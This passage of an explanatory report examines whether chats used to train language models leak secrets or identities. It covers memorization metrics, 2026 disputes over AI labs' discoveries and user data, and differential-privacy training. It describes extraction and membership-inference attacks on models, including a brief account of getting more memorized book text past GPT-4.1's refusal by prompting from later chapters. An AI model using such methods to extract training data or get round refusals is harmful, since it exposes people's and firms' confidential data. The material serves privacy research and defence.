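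mem(x) = accuracy on x of models trained with x − accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy here is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. Training two models for every record would be impractical, and chance differences between training runs would obscure the result.

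A news report on a turkey recall, full of lot numbers and sell-by dates, scored 0.21, meaning that models that had trained on it predicted 21 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that hadn't. A formulaic notice about stock options scored less than 0.04 because the dataset contained many similar notices. These models were small and trained on their data 60 times over, so the scores are probably higher than they would be in normal pre-training.

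The same subtraction also measures the effect of one record on a different text, which Zhang and colleagues call influence. For Halden, the text that matters is a competitor's question followed by an answer containing the recipe. Zhang and colleagues found the strongest influence between texts that were almost identical. They suspected that more capable models would also show influence between texts that have the same meaning but different wording, like the ones Halden's engineers wrote about the primer.

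### Why repetition exposes secrets and hides people

Repetition makes text easier to extract, but Zhang and colleagues found that it tends to lower counterfactual memorization. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates in the dataset, the correlation between the counterfactual memorization score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

Near-copies of a document can almost erase the difference between models trained with it and models trained without it. Suppose a dataset contains twenty near-copies of a document, and each model trains on a random quarter of the dataset. The chance that a model gets none of the twenty is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so nearly every model trained "without" the document has still learned the same content from a copy.

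To see both effects together, suppose each chat about Halden's primer independently has a 20% chance of teaching the model the recipe.

| Chats containing the recipe | Chance that the model learns it | Reduction from deleting one chat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 percentage points |
| 5 | 67% | 8 percentage points |
| 21 | 99% | 0.2 percentage points |

With twenty-one chats, the model almost certainly learns the recipe, and no single engineer makes much difference, which is good for Dana's privacy but bad for Halden's confidentiality. Deleting only Dana's chat would barely reduce the risk to Halden, while deleting all twenty-one would remove it.

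Real models don't necessarily follow this curve. If a model learns almost nothing from the first few copies and then improves quickly, the fifth engineer could influence it more than the first. At that stage, repetition would increase both the risk of extraction and each contributor's influence. The two move in opposite directions only once further copies add little.

Dana may also remain detectable through her phrasing. Her colleagues share her recipe but not her wording, so a membership test on her exact message could still pick up the parts only she wrote.

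### Two cases where the tests disagree

Suppose first that Dana is the only person at Halden who ever mentioned the primer to a chatbot, in a long and unusual message. A membership test might detect the message, and Dana could face discipline, even though nobody could practically extract the recipe. Hayes and colleagues found this pattern when they tried to extract the 713 training records that their attack had correctly flagged. Even when prompted with the first 50 tokens of the easiest record, the model would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next 50.

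Now suppose all twenty-one engineers wrote about the primer, and the chatbot gives a competitor the three numbers. The competitor learns the content but can't tell from the answer whose chat it came from. The model would probably have given the same answer without any one engineer's chats in its training data.

Cooper and colleagues found a public example of this in Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. They tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates and found four extractable sections, which contained widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had very likely learned these quotations from other sources. The extraction was real, but it didn't show that this book or any other particular document had supplied the text.

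### When a test finds nothing

A negative membership test doesn't show that the provider left the record out of training, so a developer can't prove deletion with one. In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, the attack did little better than guessing on many real training records, and its result for a record could change when the training software processed the data in a different order. Even a correct negative result for Dana's chat doesn't show whether the model was trained on her colleagues' chats, which contain the same recipe.

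A counterfactual score near zero can have opposite causes. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for texts too garbled for any model to learn and for texts that every model predicted well. Halden's recipe could score close to zero because the model never learned it, or because it learned the recipe from twenty other people.

A low exposure score applies only to the canary the tester inserted, at the number of copies the tester chose. A model that has thoroughly learned a recipe from twenty-one conversations may retain no trace of a random number that appeared once.

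Companies are most likely to be reassured when extraction fails, but it can fail for several reasons other than a lack of memorization. For example, the tester may have counted only exact matches. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed small differences in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from one model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that had no chance of being extracted exactly had over an 85% chance of being extracted nearly exactly.

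The model may also have refused to produce text it had memorized. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter of the Harry Potter novel, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text from the books when they started from the openings of later chapters. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning. A company that tested only this version would have concluded that the books were safe from extraction.

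Finally, these tests check for matching wording, so they can miss leaks of the facts Halden cares about. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, although the text it generated included characters and plot elements from the book. The study's 100-word minimum would also exclude Halden's recipe, which fits into one sentence. If the chatbot told a competitor to use "a bit over three percent" of the additive and cure the primer for two thirds of an hour at 80 °C, every extraction test described here would record no extraction.

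## Can de-identified chats carry a user's unpublished idea into a model?

Extraction tests check whether a model repeats text. A model could also use something it learned from a chat to solve a problem without repeating the chat itself. In 2026, several scientists asked whether this had happened to their own unpublished work.

The best-documented case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning the equations predict infinite speed after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that a smooth flow can blow up if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

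Shortly before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a related result. They proved blowup under a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. The two had worked together privately for most of a year, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant Codex. Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

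According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on these Codex sessions or had access to them. Staff told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. He has since written that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and that he isn't accusing anyone.

### Access, training and influence

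Buckmaster's question and OpenAI's replies mix three claims:

- **Access:** a researcher or an AI agent opened the pair's chats while working on the problem.
- **Training:** the chats, or something made from them, were in the data that adjusted the model's weights.
- **Influence:** without the chats, OpenAI's system would have failed to find the proof or taken longer.

Any of these can be true without all the others. A provider could train a model on Dana's chat about the primer without changing the answer the model gives a competitor. An employee could also read her chat and mention the additive to a friend at another paint company, which would influence that company's work without any model training.

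OpenAI flatly denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication, or that anyone had accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. On the question of influence, it argued that the proofs differ significantly.

The denial of access and the admission about training can both be true, because training software can process millions of nameless chats without anyone looking up Buckmaster's account. Removing his name would protect him from a curious reviewer, but the steps of his argument would still be in the text, as Halden's curing time would.

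It is less clear what "derived from their usage" includes. It could mean only ratings and counts of failed answers, or it could mean whole drafts without a name on them, which, unlike ratings, can carry a proof idea. *your data never left your computer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and said that every company with a language model does the same.

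The programmer Simon Willison has long complained that providers don't explain what "improving" a model with user data means. In his blog post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) asks whether a later model could repeat a secret access key from a Codex session, reveal a company's plans to a competitor, or solve a famous problem for someone else with the help of ChatGPT chats in which a user had partly solved it. An OpenAI employee once told Willison that the company works hard to prevent models from repeating secrets such as keys, which it calls regurgitation, but wouldn't describe how. Preventing regurgitation would do little to stop the last kind of leak, because a later model could use the user's idea without repeating their text.

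### Which months does OpenAI's later denial cover?

On 11 September, an OpenAI spokesperson went further, telling the Australian broadcaster ABC that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months had affected the system "in any way, including training". The denial covers all three claims, but only for part of the project.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before July | Buckmaster and Alpöge work through the literature and improve preliminary results |
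| About 11 July | The two months in OpenAI's later denial begin |
| 15 August | The pair obtain their Euler result |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training the internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour and sets its agents to work |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof |
| 8 September | OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data helped its models |
| 11 September | OpenAI rules out any influence from the last two months' prompts |

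The two months include the breakthrough of 15 August, so the denial probably covers the most valuable drafts. It leaves out the earlier and longer part of the project, when, by Buckmaster's account, progress was slow. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not anything Alpöge may have typed.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted the comment and asked about all the previous work. The same post asked how OpenAI could now be categorical about something it hadn't been able to rule out earlier. One possible answer is that the newest user data in the training set was more than two months old. The August drafts would then have come too late, while drafts from the spring could have been included. This is a guess. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the two-month limit or said anything more about the earlier prompts.

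OpenAI doesn't train on business accounts by default, but Live Science couldn't establish which terms applied to Buckmaster. If he had a business account or had opted out, OpenAI's rules would have kept the earlier drafts out of training as well.

### A group theorist and a biologist

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, had raised a similar question a month earlier. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten AI-generated results on long-standing problems, including the first known non-sofic group. A group is a collection of symmetries, and it is sofic if reshufflings of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as desired.

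Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT. Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers to ask whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while working on the proof. One of the researchers, Mark Sellke, replied in one line that this had not happened.

Thom now thinks this answer covered only access. If Sellke also meant training, it is hard to see how he could have been sure, since OpenAI later couldn't rule out the use of de-identified data in Buckmaster's case. Thom calls the answer dishonest in hindsight, but he doesn't claim to have proof that OpenAI used his chats. He wants the company to disclose the basis for its denial.

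Thom's evidence is suggestive at best. He switched off training on 29 June, which left his earlier chats available for training. He was surprised that OpenAI's model used the approach he had developed with the mathematician Gabor Kun, since most researchers favoured a different one. But a model could have learned anything Thom and Kun had already published without being trained on his chats.

In the third case, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege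 deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The reply answers both halves of the question Thom had asked OpenAI. But the first claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer policy, which allows training on chats if the user agrees. Perhaps the reply was about a particular model or type of account.

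| Reply | Access | Training | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to Thom, August | Denies it | Unclear | Not addressed |
| OpenAI on Buckmaster and Alpöge, 8 September | Denies it | Can't rule out de-identified data | Argues that the proofs differ |
| OpenAI on Buckmaster, 11 September | Denies it for two months | Denies it for two months | Denies it for two months |
| Anthropic on the Copenhagen work | Says its biology team has no access | Denies it | Follows from the other two answers, if they are complete |

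### How OpenAI could have found the proof without the chats

Buckmaster says that the word "forced" was a red flag for him, because almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth outside force. But he credits the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had spent several years constructing blowups with rough (non-smooth) forces. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that OpenAI also presents its 166-page proof as part of a line of research that includes their work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have started from the same papers as Buckmaster and Alpöge.

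The agents also had a simple reason to try a force. The official statement of the prize problem lists four versions, two of which allow a smooth force, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups of agents. This explains why some agents worked on the forced problem, but not why they succeeded.

Better models and a great deal of computing power may explain the success. While working towards a Navier–Stokes proof, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours proving that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't published that result, so the agents can't have simply copied it from the pair's proof of the forced case. The drafts could still have helped, since Buckmaster thinks another of the pair's unreleased results points towards the unforced case. But a system that can solve the unforced problem probably didn't need the drafts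 to solve the forced one.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress also makes independent discovery plausible. They used models that anyone can pay for, and after months of slow work they reached their main results within weeks. If public models could advance the Madrid programme that far, a stronger internal model with thousands of agents could plausibly reach the same results on its own. Trade-secret law treats independent discovery as a defence, but a scientist beaten to a result this way loses as much as one whose work somebody copied.

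OpenAI's success, or even a close resemblance between the two approaches, is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on the drafts or benefited from them, though it could have done either.

### The rumour as a leak

News of the pair's work almost certainly did influence OpenAI. The company says it began its effort on 1 September after hearing that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. "We were curious if ours could do it too," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X.

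The rumour was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced Euler problem, which is not on the list. OpenAI believed until 6 September that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and by then its own agents had a real proof.

A rumour like this can matter without revealing any step of the argument, because it changes what seems worth trying. Willison estimates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used 130 billion of them, or about $6.5 million. Suppose a company values a proof at $50 million. Spending $6.5 million makes sense only if the chance of success is above 13%, so a rumour that raises the company's estimate from 5% to 30% would justify starting the search.

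Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions in response. In a post quoted by Live Science, he wrote that this would reverse centuries of open science.

OpenAI and Buckmaster describe the leak differently. OpenAI says it only later connected the rumour with the pair, while Buckmaster says Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI. The difference matters because hearing that someone has solved a big problem encourages a competitor to start, and hearing that a smooth force works also shows them where to look. OpenAI says it hadn't seen any of the pair's work, but that doesn't show how much it had heard about it.

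Knowing who someone is can also reveal what they are working on. If people hear that a specialist in fluid equations has a major result, they can guess which problem it concerns. A provider could even notice from aggregate statistics that experts are suddenly working on a topic, without reading any one person's chats.

Halden has the same problem even when no chatbot is involved. If a supplier mentions that Halden has a primer that cures in 40 minutes, the supplier has disclosed only one of the three numbers, but a competitor now knows that such a primer is possible and can start testing additives.

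### What evidence could settle a case like this?

Some useful checks are cheap, but they mostly answer questions about access and training. Influence is much more expensive to test.

| Evidence | What it could show | Cost or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and account settings | Whether the provider's rules allowed training on the chats | Almost nothing |
| Cut-off dates for user data | That chats after a certain date were not in training | Little work, but the provider has to reveal how it trains |
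| Access logs and agents' messages | Whether a person or an agent opened the chats | An outside inspector would need to see confidential records |
| Data lineage records | Whether particular chats reached a training set | Cheap to consult, but the provider must have kept them from the start |
| Training with and without the chats | Whether the chats made a difference | Several training runs and several attempts at the proof |

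A cut-off date helps only if it covers every route into the model. OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August, but outsiders can't tell from that date how recent its data was. The company also switched its agents to a version with further training during the search. Developers sometimes train a new model on text that an older model wrote, so the older model's cut-off date can matter too. A complete answer to Thom or Buckmaster would give the date of the latest user data used at each stage.

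The obvious records to inspect are the agents' own messages, which number 4.9 million. OpenAI says it also offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. The prompts matter because the agents didn't work entirely alone. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the team to a bumble bee carrying information between groups of agents. An inspector could check whether the ideas people passed on came from the agents' earlier work, as OpenAI says, or had no earlier source in the records. Even complete records wouldn't show what the model had learned in training.

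*Data lineage* is a record of where each training example came from and what was done to it. For one of Buckmaster's drafts, it might show that a filter removed his name in March, that another program turned the draft into three practice problems, and that two of these went into a training set in June. Such a record could prove that training took place, but not that the draft influenced the model, because a model can train on a text and learn almost nothing from it.

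To test influence directly, OpenAI would have to train the model again without the pair's chats and see whether it still found the proof. This test applies counterfactual memorization to a discovery rather than to the wording of a text. One attempt per model wouldn't be enough, because agents can succeed or fail by luck. Ten attempts, five per model, would cost about $65 million at Willison's prices, excluding training.

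OpenAI could run a smaller experiment by fine-tuning a copy of an earlier version of the model on the drafts, then comparing it with the original on a difficult step of the proof. If several passes over the drafts made no difference, a few de-identified copies among an enormous number of other chats probably made none either. If the drafts did help, the experiment would show only that such a leak is possible, not that it happened in this case.

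### De-identification also hides the trail

De-identification can make these questions harder to answer. OpenAI would have to trace Buckmaster's drafts through its training data, and it can no longer look them up under his name if it has cut the link between the text and his account. This may be part of why the company couldn't rule out that the drafts were used, although it hasn't said so.

It could search for the content instead. A long draft with unusual notation would be fairly easy to find if the text were still intact, but a search for the original wording could miss it if software had rewritten it as practice problems. Halden's recipe would be even harder to find, since "40 minutes at 80 °C" could come from thousands of harmless chats.

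A provider could avoid this by pseudonymising the chats and giving an outside auditor the list that matches codes to accounts, though a thief or a court order could expose the list. Dana, who broke company rules by pasting in the recipe, would want the provider to have the list destroyed, but Halden would need it to find out whether a model had been trained on its primer.

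## Does differential privacy keep a secret?

A provider that can't trace a chat through its training data can still set a limit, before training, on how much any one chat changes the model. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change the probability of any output. It can protect Dana well. For Halden, the protection depends on how many chats contain the recipe, and with twenty-one, even a strict limit can be too weak to keep it secret.

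### The definition, symbol by symbol

Suppose a provider trains one model on all its data and another on the same data without Dana's chat. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every such pair of datasets and every possible set of results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- **D** and **D′** are two datasets that differ in one unit, here Dana's chat. Either of them can be the one that includes it.
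- **M** is the training procedure, including its random choices, and M(D) is the model it produces from D.
- **S** is any set of results, for example all models that answer a certain question with Halden's recipe.
- **Pr** is the probability of getting a result in that set.
- **ε** (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ. The number e is about 2.718, so the factor e^ε is 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1, 7.4 for ε = 2 and 2,981 for ε = 8.
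- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that factor doesn't hold. Dinh and Fioretto (2023), in *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, describe it as the probability that the guarantee fails.

The limit also covers anything people later do with the model, such as asking it a thousand questions, because the answers depend on Dana's chat only through the model.

This directly protects Dana's identity privacy. Suppose Halden thinks there is a 50% chance that the provider trained on her chat. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, no test of the model can raise that figure above 73%. If ε = 8, the limit rises to 99.97%, so the guarantee barely restricts what Halden could infer.

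### How training enforces the limit

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, set it out as a short algorithm. Like ordinary training, it uses *gradients*. The gradient of an example is a list of small changes to the weights that would make the model predict that example better. At each step, the software does the following:

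1. It picks a random batch of examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C. If C is 1 and Dana's chat produces a gradient of length 5, the software divides every number in it by 5.
4. It averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
5. It updates the weights with the noisy result.

Shortening the gradients limits how much one chat can change the weights, and the noise makes that change hard to detect. Random batches also help, because an observer doesn't know which steps used the chat. A separate calculation adds up the possible leakage over all the steps and gives ε and δ for the whole run.

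The model can still learn what many examples have in common. Shared patterns repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, while the noise points in a random direction each time and partly cancels out. A private model learns grammar this way, and it could also learn Halden's recipe, because twenty-one chats can push the weights up to twenty-one times as hard as one.

### From one chat to twenty

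Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, each chat counts as one unit, and only Dana's chat contains the recipe. If a model trained without the recipe would give a competitor all three numbers with a probability of one in a billion, training on Dana's chat can raise that probability to at most 2.7 in a billion, a risk Halden could accept.

Now suppose Dana never used the chatbot but her twenty colleagues did. Each of their twenty chats can multiply the probability by 2.7, so together they can multiply it by e²⁰, or about 485 million. In this calculation, which researchers call *group privacy*, ε becomes k × ε for k units.

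| Chats containing the recipe | Highest probability the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 2.7 in a billion |
| 5 | About 1 in 6.7 million |
| 10 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| 20 | About 0.49 |
| 21 | No limit, because the formula gives more than 1 |

If δ isn't zero, it grows as well. A δ of one in ten billion for one chat becomes about 0.03 for twenty.

The starting probability also matters. A competitor who has narrowed the recipe down to the 72,000 candidates from the exposure example could ask the model to pick one. A model trained without any information about the recipe would have a 1 in 72,000 chance of picking correctly. Eleven chats would raise the ceiling on that probability to 0.83, and with twelve the guarantee would no longer limit it.

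These are upper bounds. A model trained on all twenty-one chats might never reveal the recipe, but the bounds no longer rule out disclosure.

### What counts as one contribution?

A value of ε means little without the *unit of privacy*, which is what the guarantee counts as one contribution. Suppose each of the twenty-one engineers has two chats about the primer. Each chat fills three training sequences, the fixed-length stretches into which the software cuts its text, and the recipe comes up in every one. With ε = 1 per unit, the totals are:

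| Unit | What one unit covers | Total ε for Dana | Total ε for the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of text | 6 | 126 |
| Document | One whole chat | 2 | 42 |
| User | Everything from one account | 1 | 21 |

User-level protection suits Dana because the limit on what the model reveals about her would stay the same even if she discussed the primer every day for a year. This protection doesn't solve Halden's problem, because twenty people who share a secret still count as twenty users, so the ceiling remains 0.49.

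The provider could treat all of Halden's staff as one unit, which would bring the total for the recipe down to 1. But it would have to know which accounts belong to them, and Dana may have used a personal one. The unit would also leave out a supplier who discusses the same recipe with the chatbot.

### A guarantee for the secret itself

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) argues that confidentiality needs its own definition. Most text in a dataset isn't confidential, so protecting all of it equally makes the model worse for little benefit. When someone types their social security number into a chat, the number needs protection, but the fact that they typed one may not. The same secret can also appear in many records, which makes it harder to protect than a single record.

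Their definition keeps the inequality but changes which datasets it compares. One dataset contains Dana's original chat, and the other replaces only the recipe with a mask instead of removing the whole chat. Training is (ε, δ)-confidential for the recipe if the model's probabilities stay within the same limits whether it trains on the original or the masked chat.

If a filter masks every secret before training, both datasets become identical, so confidentiality holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0. But the model could still reveal that the provider used Dana's chat, so the training isn't differentially private. Differential privacy, however, does imply confidentiality, at least for a secret that appears in one record.

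The new definition doesn't make repetition harmless. For a secret that appears in several records, Zhao and colleagues add up the ε of every copy, as in group privacy. Their training method therefore tries to reduce the number of copies:

1. **Deduplication:** The software keeps the first copy of a repeated sentence and masks the others.
2. **Redaction:** A filter masks the secrets it recognises.
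3. **Sorting:** Every sentence with a mask goes into a private set, together with any sentence that a second, more cautious filter flags. The rest form a public set.
4. **Training:** The software alternates between ordinary training on the public set and DP-SGD on the private set.

Zhao and colleagues checked 200 records by hand and found that the first filter had caught 90% of the secrets. The cautious filter had caught all of them but had also flagged a lot of harmless text.

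They tested the method on two collections of customer-service dialogues, with a small GPT-2 and an older type of network. The secrets were details such as phone numbers and addresses. They also planted ten sentences containing random six-digit numbers, twenty times each. Exposure could reach about 20 bits, but with their method it stayed close to zero even when the first filter missed half the secrets. Membership inference did no better than guessing, and the GPT-2 model predicted text almost as well as an unprotected one.

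These results are encouraging for phone numbers but less informative about recipes. In the experiments, deduplication removed only identical text, and the planted sentences were exact copies, so deduplication alone should have reduced twenty copies to one. It would leave in place all twenty-one chats about Halden's primer, because each is worded differently.

Zhao and colleagues report that redaction lowers ε from 1.0 to 0.12 if the filter misses 10% of secrets. That figure is an average over the secrets the filter catches and those it misses. For any secret it misses, ε is still 1. If the filter misses the recipe in all twenty-one chats, the total ε for Halden is 21 again.

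### Adding noise only to the sensitive parts

Zhao and colleagues also examined *selective differential privacy*, which Weiyan Shi and colleagues proposed in 2021. A filter labels the sensitive words, and the training software adds noise only to the calculations that involve them. The model learns normally from everything else, which makes it more accurate than one trained with noise throughout.

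The weakness of this approach is that the filter can miss a secret. The model then trains on that secret without noise, and no finite ε applies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, once the filter missed any secrets, the exposure of planted numbers was about as high as in an unprotected model. A perfect filter would prevent this, but a developer who had one could mask the secrets and train without noise.

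Dinh and Fioretto found a similar weakness when they planted a three-digit bank code. Models trained with selective differential privacy usually ranked the true code among their five most likely guesses, while models trained with standard DP-SGD ranked it in the top 50. Their own method, which applies DP-SGD to whole sentences whose context suggests a secret, lowered its rank to between 80th and 200th.

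That test was easy for their method because they had trained its detector on the phrase they planted, "My bank security code is". Their proof also requires δ to be larger than the detector's miss rate. If the detector misses 2% of sensitive sentences, δ has to be above 0.02, far larger than the one in ten billion in the example above.

### Making the secret the unit

Ganesh and colleagues treat all records that contain the same secret as one group. They limit the probability that an attacker can reconstruct a given secret, rather than limiting every possible change in the model. Their approach is meant for a company that trains a model on its own data, such as a trading firm that wants a coding assistant for all its staff but keeps each team's trading algorithms from the other teams.

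In their main experiment, the stand-ins for secrets were rare words that each appeared in roughly 50 to 100 scientific abstracts. The attacker's chance of guessing a secret started at 1 in 10 billion. After training, the upper limit on that chance ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, depending on the secret. Their software gave less weight to abstracts with over-represented secrets, so it needed about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD would have needed on the full dataset.

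This is close to what Halden wants, because the limit covers all twenty-one chats together. But someone has to tell the software which records contain which secret, and Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest part in practice. Halden could do it for a model trained on its own documents, but a chatbot provider would struggle to. Dana would gain little, since the method hides what the secret is but not which records contain it.

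### Planted sentences at ε = 8

In experiments, differential privacy often protects repeated text much better than the group calculation would suggest. In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) wrote 50 sensitive sentences that would be hard for an ordinary filter to recognise, such as one mentioning a deal with another chip manufacturer to fix prices. They planted the sentences among Reddit posts, fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on the mixture, and checked whether the model would complete the last two words of each sentence.

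| Training examples containing each sentence | Differential privacy | Sentences completed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | 0 |
| 64 | None | 6 |
| 128 | None | 25 |
| 256 | None | 50 |
| 256 | ε = 8 | 0 |

The private model also failed when the researchers checked its four most likely completions. By contrast, removing names, dates and other identifiers protected only two of the 50 sentences, both of which ended in an expression of time.

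Downey and colleagues don't state the unit of privacy or δ. The private model trained on examples of at most 128 tokens, so the unit was probably one example, which contained the planted sentence four times in a row. With 256 such examples, the total ε is 8 × 256 = 2,048, and e²⁰⁴⁸ has 890 digits. The formal limit therefore allows the model to memorize every sentence perfectly, yet the test found no memorization.

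Part of the explanation is that the limit has to hold in the worst case, against an attacker who has all the model's weights, knows every other record in the dataset and uses the best possible attack. Downey and colleagues' attacker saw only the model's most likely completions, and a secret could become a thousand times more probable without appearing among them.

The noise also seems to have prevented most of the learning. The private model assigned lower probability to the correct endings after 256 examples than the ordinary model did after 32. There was no comparison with a model that had never trained on the sentences, so it's unclear whether the private model learned nothing or just too little to show up in the test.

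In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured how often a fact must recur before a differentially private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 for fifteen passes over invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or lower, the model didn't learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per pass.

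Ganesh and colleagues found that training models with much weaker noise also reduced memorization substantially, while the models predicted text almost as well as before. Most of the remaining matches with the training data were predictable text, such as "6789" after "12345".

This is good news for Halden but not a guarantee, because a stronger attack could find more, and the number of repetitions a model needs depends on its size, the noise and the rest of the data. The protection also makes the model worse at predicting text. In Downey and colleagues' experiment, the private model's uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice between about 44 equally likely tokens, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

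### Hidden text, visible contributor

Downey and colleagues' test shows that the model didn't repeat the sentences, but it doesn't show that the model hid who had supplied them. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on a billion-parameter model fine-tuned in four ways. Their strongest attack compared this model with a second one that they had fine-tuned from the same starting point on similar data.

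| | Average AUC, text unlike the pre-training data | Average AUC, text like the pre-training data |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ε = 8 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the attack at ε = 8 was clearly informative but far from certain. A simpler attack that used the original model for comparison scored only 0.51 and 0.55 at the same setting. A developer who ran only the simpler attack could easily conclude that nobody can detect who contributed.

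In the experiments at ε = 8, planted text stayed hidden, but a well-equipped attacker could still often tell whether a record had been in the training data. These results suggest that differential privacy at this setting hides the recipe more reliably than it hides Dana. A developer might expect the opposite, because differential privacy by definition limits what a model reveals about one contribution. Marek and colleagues recommend a much stricter setting, with ε below 0.1.

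### VaultGemma

The experiments so far used small models or applied differential privacy only in fine-tuning. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained with DP-SGD from the start. It was then the largest open model trained this way. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

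The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a unit can be a fragment of a book or several people's web pages. The software could also include the same document up to seven times, though it used most documents fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so for a one-page document that appears seven times, the total ε is 14, and the probability of a one-in-a-billion event could rise to about 1 in 800.

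The team ran an extraction test on about a million samples from the training data, prompting the model with 50 tokens from each and comparing its next 50 tokens with the original text. They looked for exact matches and for continuations that differed by up to 10%, and found neither. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some of its training text.

VaultGemma is considerably less useful than a normal model of its size. On a trivia test, it got 11% of the questions right, compared with 40% for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 6% for GPT-2, which is from 2019. On a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short description, it scored 39%, compared with 61% for Gemma 3 1B and 48% for GPT-2. Google's team estimates that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training.

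In a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but "in general VaultGemma will be able to provide that information" if many sequences contain it. This is a strength for public knowledge, since a model that couldn't learn widely repeated facts would be useless. But the training software has no way to distinguish a fact that many people know from a secret that many people share. At ε = 2, the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-billion event once eleven sequences contain the secret, and Halden's engineers would supply at least twenty-one if each chat filled its own sequence.

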